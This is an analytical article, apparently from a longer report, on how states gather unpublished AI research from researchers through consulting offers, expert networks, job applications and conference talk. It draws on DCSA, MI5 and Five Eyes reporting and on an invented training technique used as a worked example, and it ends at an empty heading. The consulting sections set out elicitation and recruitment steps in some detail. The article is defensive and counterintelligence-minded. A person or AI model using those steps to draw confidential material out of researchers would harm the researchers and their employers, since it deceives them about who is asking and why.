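# How states collect unpublished AI research through academic and professional contact

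## What is unpublished AI research, and why would a state seek it through ordinary contact?

Unpublished AI research consists of methods, results and working knowledge about AI systems that their holders have not made public, whether or not they plan to publish later. It includes company code, half-written papers, chat messages and what researchers remember of their work. Companies guard some of it as a commercial asset, while university researchers mostly hold theirs back until a paper is ready. Governments want it because AI has military and economic uses, and because a country that learns another's methods can skip part of the work of developing them. An intelligence service can break into computers to get it, but it can also have someone ask for it, such as a consultant's client, a research funder, a manuscript reviewer, a visiting student or a stranger at a conference.

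In July 2026 former US officials told the House Intelligence Committee that China would use a range of intelligence methods to obtain proprietary AI technology. Defense One's report on the hearing, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), described the motive as economic, because the research lets a rival close a gap without spending the money and time it would otherwise need. How much a rival saves depends on what it learns, and the witnesses, who were arguing for more counterintelligence resources, did not quantify what China had gained.

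### The kinds of unpublished research

People in the field often use "algorithmic secrets" to mean undisclosed techniques for building or training a model, as distinct from the trained model itself. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, reserved the term for the key breakthroughs on the way to human-level AI. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, used a broader definition that included any new technique or design know-how that materially improves an AI system. It sorted these insights by whether they help before and during training, improve a model after its main training, or make a finished model run better or more cheaply.

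To understand what can leak in a conversation, it is more useful to sort knowledge by the form it takes. The technique and numbers in the following example are invented. Language models learn from an enormous body of text, and suppose they are normally trained on each document once. A frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable general models) finds that its models improve if, in the last fifth of training, they are trained again on documents they have only partly learned. This technique, called "late replay" here, cuts the computing needed for a given level of performance by a quarter.

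| Kind of unpublished research | What it would be for late replay |
|---|---|
| Core idea | Show half-learned documents again near the end of training |
| Full training recipe | The rule for choosing documents, the moment to start, the size of the model's adjustments at each step, and the code that runs all this on thousands of chips |
| Data choices | Near-duplicate documents must go first, or the model merely memorises them |
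| Failed experiments | Replay from the start of training made models worse; choosing documents by length did nothing |
| Evaluation methods | The gain shows only on large models, and only on an in-house test with long documents |
| Tacit knowledge | What a healthy run looks like in the hours after replay begins, and when to stop a bad one |
| Plans | The next flagship model will use late replay, and a second team is trying it on computer code |

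Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that is hard to write down and passes mainly through conversation or joint work. The rows overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a single training recipe may exist as code, as internal documents and as something its developers know, and each form is open to a different kind of theft. They also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their expert workshop thought the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying most current language models, was compact enough to have leaked through a chat at a party.

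### What a rival learns from a hint, a draft, the code and the author

If one in ten ideas of this sort works, a rival with similar computers and staff but no help should expect to try ten ideas to find one that works. If a fair test of each idea takes 20 experimental runs (five ways of choosing the documents times four moments at which to start the replay), the rival would need 200 runs.

Now someone at the lab lets slip that showing the model some documents twice, near the end of training, turned out to help. The rival now knows which idea to test and when to start it, which leaves only five runs to try. All five will fail if the rival has not removed near-duplicates from its data. The hint may be most useful at that point, because knowing that a competitor got late replay to work gives the rival a reason to keep looking for the missing condition. A team that had thought of the idea by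 itself would probably drop it after those failures.

A draft paper would contain the selection rule, the starting moment and the measured gain, so a rival would apparently have only one run left to do. If the lab plans to publish anyway, the rival gains only the months until publication. Drafts also leave out details. "We applied standard cleaning" might be the only description of how the lab handled near-duplicates.

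The code contains the settings that nobody thought worth writing up. But those settings fit the lab's own data, chips and model size, and the final version of a program rarely includes the reasons for choosing them. The rival can run late replay but doesn't know which setting to change for a model twice as large.

An hour's conversation with the author provides a different kind of information. She could not recite the code, but she can explain that the near-duplicates matter more than the selection rule, that small test models will show nothing, that two obvious variants fail, and what her colleagues are trying next. The conversation is most useful to someone who already has the draft or the code, because he can ask about the exact step where his own runs go wrong.

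Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, though a weaker actor might sell it or pass it on. For an actor with those resources, the recipe gives a longer-lasting advantage than a stolen model would. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who had obtained the method before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have used it to improve every later model it trained.

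Knowing what failed is useful to a rival too. On the assumptions above, learning that one idea does not work saves a rival 20 runs, if it would otherwise have tried that idea, while learning which idea works saves 180. But a lab accumulates about nine failures for each success, so the full list of failures is worth about as much as the success, and people are likely to guard it less. Researchers routinely pass on unpublished results like these as ordinary collegial help. The Hacker News thread *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* (2025) quotes a scientist who had struggled for weeks with one AI method until a friend at another university told him that he had also got poor results with it.

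It is hard for outsiders to tell how much a developer spent finding a method that works, and the cost of the final training run is a poor guide. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this figure left out the earlier research and the experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Analysts estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total, but that hardware also served other purposes, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the cost of the research.

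### How this differs from hacking, stolen models and distillation

A state has other routes to a rival's AI, and public debate often conflates them. Hackers enter systems without permission. Thieves who take a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model at once. Distillation means prompting one model and training another on its answers; CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, treats the adversarial form as a separate problem from industrial espionage and notes that many developers distil models legitimately. Employees may copy files they were authorised to open. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that at least two frontier AI companies have lost research-related property in thefts of this general kind.

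Distilling a model trained with late replay would give the rival some of the model's abilities but would not reveal the method. Stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model, but a training trick may leave no trace that an outsider would recognise. A product can also show publicly that an idea works, as "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, did once companies sold them. To learn a trick that leaves no trace, the rival must get at the lab's files or its people.

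In collection through contact, someone who has the knowledge passes it on during a conversation, a review or a joint project, and may never learn that it mattered. The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked human intelligence as their top concern, above technical attacks. That ranking is a judgement about what is feasible, not a count of reported approaches. An operation could also combine contact with technical attacks, for instance by using a friendly exchange to find out whose laptop is worth breaking into.

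A rival's progress does not prove that it collected anything. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) listed cyber intrusion, insiders and distillation as real threats to American AI companies, but added that Chinese AI scientists are innovative in their own right and that policy should not assume otherwise. A Chinese team could discover late replay independently by doing the 200 runs itself.

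### Why AI research travels by contact

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, while companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models it counted for 2025. University and company researchers each have something the other wants, and they meet constantly, at conferences and elsewhere. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, drew about 26,400 people in 2025, including online attendees. Papers often appear online as preprints before any journal or conference has reviewed them, so colleagues may share a result well before its formal publication.

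AI researchers routinely write papers with colleagues in other countries. Stanford HAI credits the United States with a part in 46 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, China with 41 and Australia with 14. Those three figures alone add up to 101 because a paper counts once for every country among its authors' affiliations. Co-authors see, and need to see, each other's data, drafts and abandoned attempts.

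Researchers also take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs. In June 2026 two prominent researchers left Google DeepMind within 48 hours, Fortune (2026) reported. One was Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer. Other recent leavers had gone to DeepMind's chief rivals. Contracts can stop a leaver from taking files or disclosing particular facts, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that they do not stop the spread of tacit expertise and general insight. It also cites research finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China. This means that professional friendships in the field often run between China and the countries competing with it, though the figure does not show whom these researchers work for.

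A collector needs no special cover. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that AI researchers come from a culture of open discussion, that they may not know which technical details their employer considers protected, and that dinners and poster sessions make people less guarded.

### How frontier labs came to publish less

That culture formed when the leading labs published nearly all their important work. Google researchers described the transformer in an open paper in 2017, and competitors built their products on it. Eight years later, one DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quoted the newspaper's report, which described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and said researchers had to persuade several colleagues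 before publishing. DeepMind blocked some papers outright, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. It also held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, according to Sherwood News's *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, so keeping its methods secret was not the only motive. All three accounts rely on the same Financial Times report, which drew on interviews with current and former staff, so they count as one source.

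Developers also release training code less often than they used to. They released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made that code open source for only four. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in number. Stanford HAI also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. The list of notable models is hand-picked, but the selection alone is unlikely to explain a change this large.

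A company may let anyone download a model's weights and still keep quiet about how it made them. Stanford University (2025) compared 13 companies and found DeepSeek and Meta, both major open developers, quite opaque. According to a July 2026 preprint, which the blog (Roughly) Daily cites through a news report, more than half of private AI companies worth over $1 billion had never led a scientific paper. This is weaker evidence and has limited bearing on frontier labs, because many of those firms sell applications and may have had little research to publish.

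*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) attributes most of the shift away from open publication to commercial interest, and judges that the security of algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than that of model weights. In 2017 anyone could read how the best systems worked, but now much of that knowledge reaches outsiders, including foreign collectors, only if someone who has it talks. The people who have it learned their trade when discussing such work openly was the norm.

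### Where ordinary scholarship ends

Elicitation is drawing out information through conversation that seems ordinary. In *Safeguarding Academia*, an August 2025 bulletin, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center describes it as structured, aimed at specific facts, and unnoticed by the target. For example, someone who wanted to learn what an author had kept secret about near-duplicates might say over dinner that replaying documents can never work, then wait for the author to correct him.

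The bulletin also warns of "non-traditional collectors", without defining them. The usual sense is a researcher, student, businessperson or other non-spy who gathers knowledge that serves a state, knowingly or not. Those last words make the label very wide. It fits a doctoral student who goes home after her degree and uses what she learned, which is what doctoral students are supposed to do. A fair test has to look at conduct, and three things separate improper collection from scholarship. Any one of them is enough:

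- **A concealed sponsor or purpose.** The person asking hides who pays for the work or what it is for, so the person answering cannot decide sensibly how much to share.
- **A breach of confidence.** Someone passes on what they received under a duty to keep it private, or knowingly gets another person to do so.
- **A request beyond the agreed scope.** A consultant's client, a visitor or a collaborator presses for material outside what the two sides arranged.

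The list does not include nationality. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center calls China's government the broadest and most persistent espionage threat to the United States, and also names Russia. It says its concern is with China's government, party and intelligence services, not with Chinese people.

Breach of confidence here covers more than the theft of trade secrets. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), American law protects a trade secret if it is not generally known, has economic value because it is not known, and its owner takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret. A university draft that its author has emailed to a dozen colleagues might well fail the last condition, but a reviewer who forwards it to a competing group has still broken a confidence.

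Reading published work counts as scholarship, whoever does the reading. The American bulletin is less clear on this. It lists a Chinese advance in nuclear reactors among the harms to the United States, and attributes the advance largely to China's ability to "exploit publicly available U.S. research". That may be a strategic loss, but by the three criteria it is not improper collection. An agency that counts the two together will overstate how much improper collection takes place.

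The bulletin also describes a first hard case, in which an aerospace engineering professor in Michigan accepted a Chinese student who had expressed interest in his research and said she was from a civilian institution. She turned out to be associated with a college for military officers. The professor said she pressed him for sensitive information and seemed to want it for military satellites. If the agency has the facts right, the false affiliation is enough to make the contact improper, and the pressure for more than he had offered supports that conclusion. The claim of a military purpose rests on his impression, and the agency doesn't report what she obtained or any charge against her. If she had named the military college at the start, the case would be much less clear. He could have refused her, or accepted her and declined to discuss some subjects, and only a push past those limits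 would have been improper.

The second case is invented. A professor on a foreign government's payroll, whose badge shows his university, stops at a conference poster by the author of late replay. The poster is on another topic, but he mentions that his group tried repeating documents in training without success, and asks whether it has worked for her. She tells him to remove the near-duplicates. She has not considered whether this advice is confidential, but her employer thinks it is. He goes home, fixes his training runs and describes the improvement in his yearly report to the ministry.

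The lab has lost a secret and a foreign state has gained it, yet the professor hid nothing, broke no promise and asked the kind of question that poster sessions exist for. The breach, if it counts as one, was hers. If the ministry had given him a list of questions before he flew out and he had kept quiet about it, the same conversation, word for word, would have been elicitation for a concealed sponsor. Neither she nor anyone standing beside them could have told the difference.

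## How often are such approaches reported?

Neither the professor nor the researcher behind late replay would have reported their conversation at the poster, so no official count would include it. Official counts include only approaches that someone notices and reports to the authorities, and most researchers have no duty to report them. American defence contractors do, and the most detailed public figures come from them.

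The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees security at "cleared" contractors, the companies and universities that may do classified work. These contractors must send the agency a suspicious contact report about any possible attempt to gain improper access or to compromise an employee. DCSA's latest annual study, released in January 2026, covers fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024). About 13,000 facilities had to report that year, and they filed more than 32,000 reports. From these, the agency identified more than 2,700 incidents as illicit attempts to obtain information or technology.

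That is roughly one incident for every twelve reports, or one for every five facilities. The other reports did not all describe innocent contact, since the agency may have lacked evidence in some cases, and several reports can describe one incident. Air University's *Agency protects DoD classified work from adversaries* quotes an agency official who gave a higher rate of 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports out of 30,000 contacts a year. He may have been describing another year or using a looser test. In both sets of figures, most reports do not pass the agency's own review.

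### What the categories mean

DCSA classifies each incident by method of operation, which is the scheme for getting the information, and by method of contact, which is the channel the collector uses to make the approach. If a stranger emails an engineer and offers a fee for an hour's advice on radar, the method of operation is "exploitation of experts" and the method of contact is email. The percentages for methods of operation and methods of contact describe the same incidents, so they can't meaningfully be added together.

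In the latest study (DCSA, 2026), résumé submission was the most common method of operation, at 28% of reported attempts. Exploitation of experts, which covers paid consultations and requests to specialists, accounted for 21%, and exploitation of business activities, such as partnerships and supplier relationships, for 16%. Email was the most common method of contact, at 32%.

DCSA also counts résumés among the methods of contact, where it separates academic applications from professional ones. In fiscal year 2021, academic résumés made up 35% of contacts from the Near East and professional résumés 15%, according to *Targeting U.S. Technologies* (2022). Résumé submission also made up 50% of the methods of operation for that region, so DCSA probably counted the same applications in both lists. Academic résumés made up only 10% of contacts from East Asia and the Pacific, compared with 45% for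 email.

One incident DCSA described in that edition shows how little an applicant has to do to be included. A student from East Asia applied for a postdoctoral post at an American university that did classified software research for the Pentagon. The student's government scholarship required regular progress reports to the nearest embassy or consulate, acceptance of guidance from embassy staff, a pledge of loyalty, and at least two years back home after the studies ended. A university would have good reason to be cautious and ask about such an arrangement. But DCSA's description mentions no concealment, breach of confidence or request for restricted material, so by the three criteria set out earlier, the application was not yet improper collection.

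Many of the other incidents have little to do with research. Supply chain exploitation was the most common method of operation from East Asia and the Pacific in 2021, at 25%, and mostly involved companies trying to sell microelectronic components to contractors. In another example from the same edition, a foreign electronics firm linked to a military buyer sends repeated emails to try to buy export-controlled parts. The agency's total therefore includes a good deal of trade in components and can't be read as a count of approaches to scientists.

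The published shares do not allow even a rough estimate of how many approaches concerned AI. DCSA sorts the targets into broad technology categories, and AI work could be part of an incident filed under aircraft or sensors. In January 2026, DCSA named aeronautic systems, software and other advanced services as the most sought-after. The 2022 edition listed AI software, along with turbine engines and satellite communications, as examples of technology that East Asian collectors wanted and could not produce at home, but gave no number for AI.

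### Are the approaches becoming more common?

Résumé submission was already the leading method in fiscal year 2021, when it accounted for a third of reported attempts, and exploitation of experts was already second. Résumé submission's share has since fallen to 28%. These figures cast doubt on DCSA's announcement of its latest study, which claimed in its headline that foreign adversaries "increasingly" used résumés and described a significant shift from technical cyberattacks towards human-focused tactics.

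The share may have dipped in between and then recovered. The number of résumés may also have grown even though their share fell, because total reports rose from nearly 24,000 to more than 32,000. The 2022 edition gave the number of incidents of real concern only as "thousands", so this can't be checked from the published totals. 2021 was also an unusual year for comparison, since the pandemic kept business travellers at home and reduced the use of some other methods.

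The share for exploitation of experts grew from below about 17% in 2021 to 21% in the latest study. The 2021 figure is inferred from résumé submission being more than twice as common as the next method. East Asia and the Pacific rose from 38% to 43% of reports over the same period. Both changes are modest, and two data points are too few to establish a trend.

Comparisons with earlier years are riskier, because the agency changed what it counted. For fiscal year 2018, DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* gave a total of 6,026 suspicious contact reports from about 13,000 facilities. The agency had already assessed these reports and saw at least an even chance in each that someone had attempted improper access. The total therefore can't be soundly compared with the 32,000 reports of 2024, which would imply a fivefold increase, or with the 2,700 incidents, which would imply a fall of more than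 half.

A higher total can also mean that contractors report more. The agency launched an awareness campaign with its latest study, urging employees to file suspicious contact reports on their own initiative. If the campaign works, the next total will rise even if foreign collectors do nothing differently.

### What the agency cannot see

An AI lab has no duty to report to DCSA unless it holds a clearance, and the reporting system exists to protect classified and sensitive defence work. A lab's unpublished training methods may be extremely valuable without falling into either category. The figures from defence contractors therefore do not show whether labs are approached more or less often than contractors are. Labs could be approached more often because they are prominent and their staff constantly meet outsiders, or less often because a collector interested in weapons has little to gain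 from them.

The figures also count attempts rather than losses, so a rejected application and a successful theft each add one incident. In the 2022 edition, the agency said it could not publicly estimate how much targeting went unnoticed or unreported. This gap matters most for elicitation, because targets seldom notice it. The data probably overrepresent clumsy emails and include very few cases of skilled elicitation over dinner.

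It is also often unclear who was behind an incident. In 35% of the incidents in the latest study, the collector was an individual with no confirmed affiliation. In 2021 the share was nearly half, which the agency attributed mainly to résumés. The agency concedes that some of the solicitations it counted were legitimate, and it wrote in 2022 that most Near Eastern students in the United States were there for legitimate reasons. It counts an approach as an incident if it judges the approach probably improper, which does not establish that a government sent anyone.

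The public editions also don't break the totals down by country. "East Asia and the Pacific" includes China, but also Japan, South Korea and Australia, which are American allies. "Europe and Eurasia" includes Britain and Germany as well as Russia, and the Near East includes Israel. DCSA came close to acknowledging allied collection in 2022, when it wrote that some East Asian countries wanted American technology to deter aggression in their region. The published figures don't support news reports that attribute the 43% to China.

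Some of the published percentages are wrong. The 2022 edition attributes 62% of all reported attempts to commercial entities from East Asia and the Pacific, although the whole region accounted for only 38% of reports. The agency probably meant 62% of the attempts by commercial entities. For Africa, the edition gives two methods of operation a share of 82% each, but the agency must have meant 82% for both together. These errors don't undermine the general picture, but they are a reason not to base an argument on a single percentage.

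### Britain's counts of online approaches

MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, has published totals for one channel, social media and professional networking sites. It gave its first count in April 2021. Fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 UK nationals over the previous five years, according to the BBC's *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets*. Those approached included staff in almost every government department and in key industries, and many were thought to have engaged with the profiles at first.

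Thirteen months later, the figure of 10,000 appeared again with a different time span. The UK government's *New app to counter malicious approaches online*, a press notice of May 2022, said that over 10,000 people had been targets "in the last year". In the same notice, the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, spoke of over 10,000 disguised approaches but gave no period. Either the yearly rate had risen to about five times the earlier average, or someone in government had presented a five-year total as an annual one. McCallum's wording fits the second explanation better.

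In October 2023 the head of MI5 told the BBC that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in the UK (*MI5 head warns of 'epic scale' of Chinese espionage*). The article called this double the previous figure, but that figure, from 2021, covered hostile states in general rather than China alone.

| Published | Count | What it counts | Period | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
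| April 2021 (BBC) | At least 10,000 | UK nationals approached by fake profiles on LinkedIn | Five years | Hostile states |
| May 2022 (UK government) | Over 10,000 | UK nationals targeted on sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook | "The last year" | Foreign spies |
| October 2023 (BBC) | Over 20,000 | People in the UK approached on professional networking sites | Not stated | Suspected Chinese agents |
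| January 2026 (DCSA's study) | Over 2,700 | Incidents at cleared US contractors that the agency judged illicit | Fiscal year 2024 | Foreign entities, including individuals of unknown affiliation |

The British totals are larger than the American one, but that doesn't mean Britain faces more collection. MI5 counted people from all walks of life who had received a message, mostly over several years, while DCSA counted only incidents that had passed a review, in one industry and one year. MI5 also hasn't said how it identifies a profile as a spy's, or how many of the people approached worked in research.

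McCallum did single out research in 2023. He said that over the previous year MI5 had seen more than 20 instances of Chinese companies considering or trying to gain access to sensitive technology from British firms and universities while hiding China's role. For universities, this figure is more useful than the 20,000 because it covers cases that involve concealment. He also named AI among the fields where theft would matter, but did not say how many of the cases involved it.

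China denies the accusations. Britain, the United States and their three partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned about fake job advertisements in June 2026, and the Chinese embassy in London called the claims entirely false. Antena 3's *MI5 arată cum spionii chinezi păcălesc militari și angajați din guvernul britanic*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's, also quotes the embassy's countercharge that the alliance is the world's largest intelligence organisation and spies everywhere. That may well be true, but it does not answer the claim about the advertisements. MI5 is also concerned about Russia, which McCallum called "aggressor number one" in October 2026. He said that MI5 was devoting more resources to state threats than during the Cold War, according to Meduza's *Britain’s domestic intelligence agency is devoting more resources to foreign threats* (2026). A service with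 more people looking for approaches will probably find more of them.

### What a warning sign is worth

All these counts lack a total to compare them with. DCSA knows how many suspicious résumés contractors reported, but not how many résumés they received. LinkedIn has a huge volume of innocent contact and ordinary fraud. The company blocked 11.6 million fake accounts at registration in the first half of 2021, and few of those can have belonged to spies.

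This matters to anyone who screens applicants, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a group of universities receives 10,000 applications for research posts, 20 of them directed by foreign states. The universities look for a warning sign, such as a gap in the applicant's account of past employers, which appears in 80% of the state-directed applications and 5% of the others. They would flag 16 of the 20 state-directed applications, missing four, along with 499 of the 9,980 ordinary ones. About 3% of the 515 flagged applications would be state-directed.

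The sign is still informative, since it raises the chance that an application is state-directed from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 32. That is enough to justify an hour of checking. It is nowhere near enough to justify a rejection, because a university that turned away everyone with the sign would lose 31 honest applicants for each state-directed one. Changing one assumption at a time shows what the result depends on:

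| Assumption changed | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 499 | 3% |
| The sign catches all 20 | 20 | 499 | 4% |
| The sign flags only 1% of ordinary applicants | 16 | 100 | 14% |
| States direct 200 applications, not 20 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| The "sign" is a nationality that 3,000 applicants share, including all 20 | 20 | 2,980 | 0.7% |

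A warning sign becomes much more useful if it flags fewer honest people, but hardly more useful if it catches more state-directed applicants. Nationality is the least useful sign, even on the extreme assumption that every state-directed applicant comes from one country, because so many other people come from there too.

A further check on the 515 flagged applicants would help more. Suppose the universities ask each named employer to confirm the applicant's history, and this exposes 12 of the 16 state-directed applicants but wrongly casts doubt on 10 of the 499 others. The universities would then have to question only 22 people closely, more than half of them state-directed. However, eight of the original 20 state-directed applicants would get through. In practice the number might be higher, since an applicant whom a state has prepared well enough to pass one check may also pass the next.

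Nobody has measured how many applications states direct, so no university or lab knows which row of the table describes it. This uncertainty favours checks simple enough to apply to every applicant, such as asking who funds them and confirming their affiliation with the institution they name. The student who told the Michigan professor that she came from a civilian institution might have failed such a check. The scholarship holder in DCSA's example could have passed it by answering honestly, and the university would then have had to decide whether it could accept a researcher who reports to an embassy.

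## How do consulting offers and unsolicited requests work?

When a stranger offers to pay a researcher for an hour of consulting, the researcher must work out for herself who wants the answers and why. Such offers fall under "exploitation of experts", the second most common scheme in the American defence figures.

Many consulting offers and unsolicited requests are genuine. In its 2025 bulletin for universities, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that real or fictitious companies with bad intentions hire scientists as short-term consultants. The work helps these companies turn academic knowledge into products, speed up development and reach established research networks. Honest clients pay for the same things, so a researcher can tell little from the type of work requested. She has to look at who is funding it and where the client's questions lead.

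### From a trial report to inside information

The Five Eyes' *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a short bulletin from June 2026, gives the most detailed official account of how the questions progress. According to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*, it was the alliance's first joint bulletin of its kind and concerned thousands of advertisements. The agencies attribute the scheme to China's military intelligence services and say it targets people with access to government information. They do not mention AI researchers, but a recruiter could use the same method on them by changing the subject of the questions.

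| Step | What the recruiter gains | What the recipient can see |
|---|---|---|
| A job advertisement from a supposed consultancy, think tank or recruitment firm | A CV, which shows what the applicant is likely to know | A vague role, unnamed clients and a firm with no traceable history |
| An online interview | A sense of her contacts and her access | More interest in whom she knows than in what she can do |
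| A paid trial report on a harmless subject | A working relationship and a sample of her knowledge | High pay for a summary of public sources |
| More specific questions, often on an encrypted messaging app | Judgements and details that nobody has published | Complaints that the report lacks "insider" content; a change of channel |
| A request for non-public material | The material itself | The request, a higher fee and perhaps a payment from a stranger's account |

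The trial report matters most because it establishes a paid relationship, although the recruiter may have no use for its contents. A competent person could write it from newspapers. The researcher receives anything from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, and the client seems pleased. When the client later asks for something more privileged, she has already worked for them, and the request is only slightly bolder than the previous one. NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, a notice from New Zealand's security service, says that by the time people realise something is wrong, they have often already shared information they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

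In a case announced in June 2026, the Justice Department said that fake consultancies had used contracts and confidentiality agreements to appear legitimate. A confidentiality agreement also gives the recruit a reason not to ask colleagues about the client, though one of them might well have received the same offer.

Wes Bryant had worked in a Pentagon office that tried to reduce civilian harm in military operations. After he left, a supposed Malaysian think tank called MRDA paid him $1,200 for a report on how the Trump administration might approach a security agreement with Australia and Britain. He used only public sources. The recruiter then pressed him to improve the report, which Bryant took as an attempt to get more sensitive material, according to Outlook India's account of a CNN investigation from November 2026. Former colleagues later told him that MRDA did not exist and that its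 representative had contacted other Pentagon staff, according to another summary of the investigation, LB.ua's *CNN* (2026). The research group Citizen Lab judged that MRDA was probably related to China, but found no conclusive digital evidence of a link to the Chinese government.

Most of the signs in the table are weak on their own, because honest clients also pay well, keep their plans quiet and use encrypted apps. But the recipient can recognise a request for non-public material without knowing who the client is, and the right answer is the same for every client.

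Some people ask directly, without any preliminaries. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center describes a 2023 email in which someone from a country under American sanctions asked an academic who also did classified work to collaborate on advanced missile technology. The sender claimed expertise in an unrelated field but also claimed to have worked with American academics on hypersonics, a mismatch visible in the email itself. Such a request takes almost no effort to send, so it can be worthwhile even if nearly everyone ignores it.

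### What an AI engineer might give away

Suppose an engineer works at the lab that discovered late replay, a fictional technique of repeating half-learned documents near the end of training. An advisory firm offers her $400 an hour to explain "trends in training efficiency" to a client planning to buy many chips. She intends to keep her employer's secrets.

| Question | Her answer | What kind of answer it is |
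|---|---|---|
| How fast is training getting cheaper? | She cites published estimates | Public |
| Do developers normally show a model each document once? | Yes, and she names two papers that say so | Public |
| Here are ten published ideas for saving computing power. Which would you bet on? | "Repeating some of the data. People gave up on that too early." | Revealing in combination |
| Which part of a long training run needs the most attention? | "The last fifth or so." | Revealing in combination |
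| What do newcomers get wrong about data? | "They leave near-duplicates in." | Revealing in combination |
| How much did your lab save by repeating data? | She declines | Confidential |
| How would you choose which documents to repeat? | She declines, because she would be describing her lab's rule | Confidential |

She has refused both direct requests for secrets, and her employer might have approved each of her answers on its own. Her advice about near-duplicates, for example, could come from a textbook. But together, her bet on repeated data and her remark about the last fifth of training would cut a rival's search for late replay from 200 experimental runs to five, and her advice about near-duplicates would help the rival avoid the mistake that would make all five fail.

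The client can't be sure that her opinions reflect her lab's results, since engineers have pet theories. Suppose it treats her favourite, late replay, as only one of three promising ideas and tests it last. It would then use 20 runs on each of the two wrong ideas and five on late replay, for a total of 45, which is still less than a quarter of the 200 it would otherwise need.

Her refusals can also help the client. If she talks freely about nine of the ideas and stops at the tenth, the client can guess why. She would be safer declining to rank the ideas at all, or reporting only what the papers say about each. Either choice makes her less useful as a consultant, and an honest client may feel they didn't get what they paid for.

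The three revealing answers can come from different people. A collector could put one question to each of three engineers at the same lab, using a different firm each time, and none of them would have said anything remarkable. The Five Eyes agencies make a similar argument about government information, warning that collectors can combine unclassified details with more sensitive reporting to form a full picture. The argument is sound, but their bulletin gives no example of a secret pieced together this way, so it does not show how often the method works.

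### Expert networks and the unnamed client

Expert network companies already arrange paid conversations with specialists, so a collector doesn't have to invent an advisory firm. For example, an investment fund considering an investment in a maker of data-centre equipment asks one of these companies for someone who has run a large cluster of chips. The company finds an engineer and sets up a call. The fund pays the company, which keeps a share and pays the engineer by the hour.

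The expert network knows who signed the contract but may tell the engineer only that the client is "an investor". If the client is a consultancy working for someone else, even the network may not know who will read the notes.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center accepts that the industry has a legitimate purpose, but says some of these companies have connected employees of cleared defence contractors with unidentified third parties seeking protected information. In fiscal year 2023, the companies offered to pay such employees for consultations on subjects including hypersonic missiles, fighter aircraft, drones and cybersecurity. Some sent lists of questions whose answers would have revealed sensitive or export-controlled information. The companies were based in China, Russia, the United States, Britain, Germany, Israel and Canada, so an expert can't rely on a company's address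 to judge the risk.

The agency did not include AI in its list of subjects. It described the recipients of the information only as "suspected foreign entities" and did not say how many requests there were or what anyone obtained.

Expert networks have compliance rules, many of which developed in response to insider trading. From 2010 American prosecutors charged employees and consultants of one network with passing companies' confidential information to investors. Reputable networks now typically make experts promise not to disclose confidential information, and many bar them from discussing their current employer. These rules are largely company policies, so they vary, and the expert usually has to judge what is confidential. Rules designed for the stock market are also a poor fit for research, because a remark about why a training method fails on small models could save a rival weeks of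 work even though it is unlikely to affect a share price.

An honest expert network can enforce all its rules and still unknowingly serve a collector. An engineer who can't identify the client can't judge what her answers are worth to it, or find out whether it has already questioned her colleagues. The network might notice repeated bookings from one client, but not if the client spreads them across several networks.

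Investors often hide their names to avoid revealing a deal, so an anonymous client isn't necessarily improper. An expert who knowingly accepts an unnamed client can still judge what is safe to share, by saying only what she would tell her employer's closest competitor. If the client gives a false name, she can't judge this properly, because she thinks she knows who the client is.

Chinese authorities have similar concerns about foreign clients. In May 2023 Chinese state television reported raids on Capvision, a Chinese expert network company, and accused foreign organisations of using consulting firms to obtain state secrets.

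The American bulletin also describes a South Korean consulting firm that advertised for American semiconductor experts to work for unspecified clients, offering more than $300 an hour. According to the agency, a later review found that the firm was a front for China's People's Liberation Army. An applicant would have seen a firm in an allied country offering a plausible professional fee. The only obvious warning was that it did not name its clients.

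The agency didn't name the firm, describe the review or say whether anyone took the work. The FBI and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency co-published the bulletin, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Warns of Rising Export Control Risks for Academia, Researchers*. Their backing gives the claim more official weight, but outsiders can't check it. The case concerned chip expertise, which matters to AI because developers train models on thousands of chips, but it is not evidence that anyone collected unpublished AI methods.

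### What governments allege about fake consultancies

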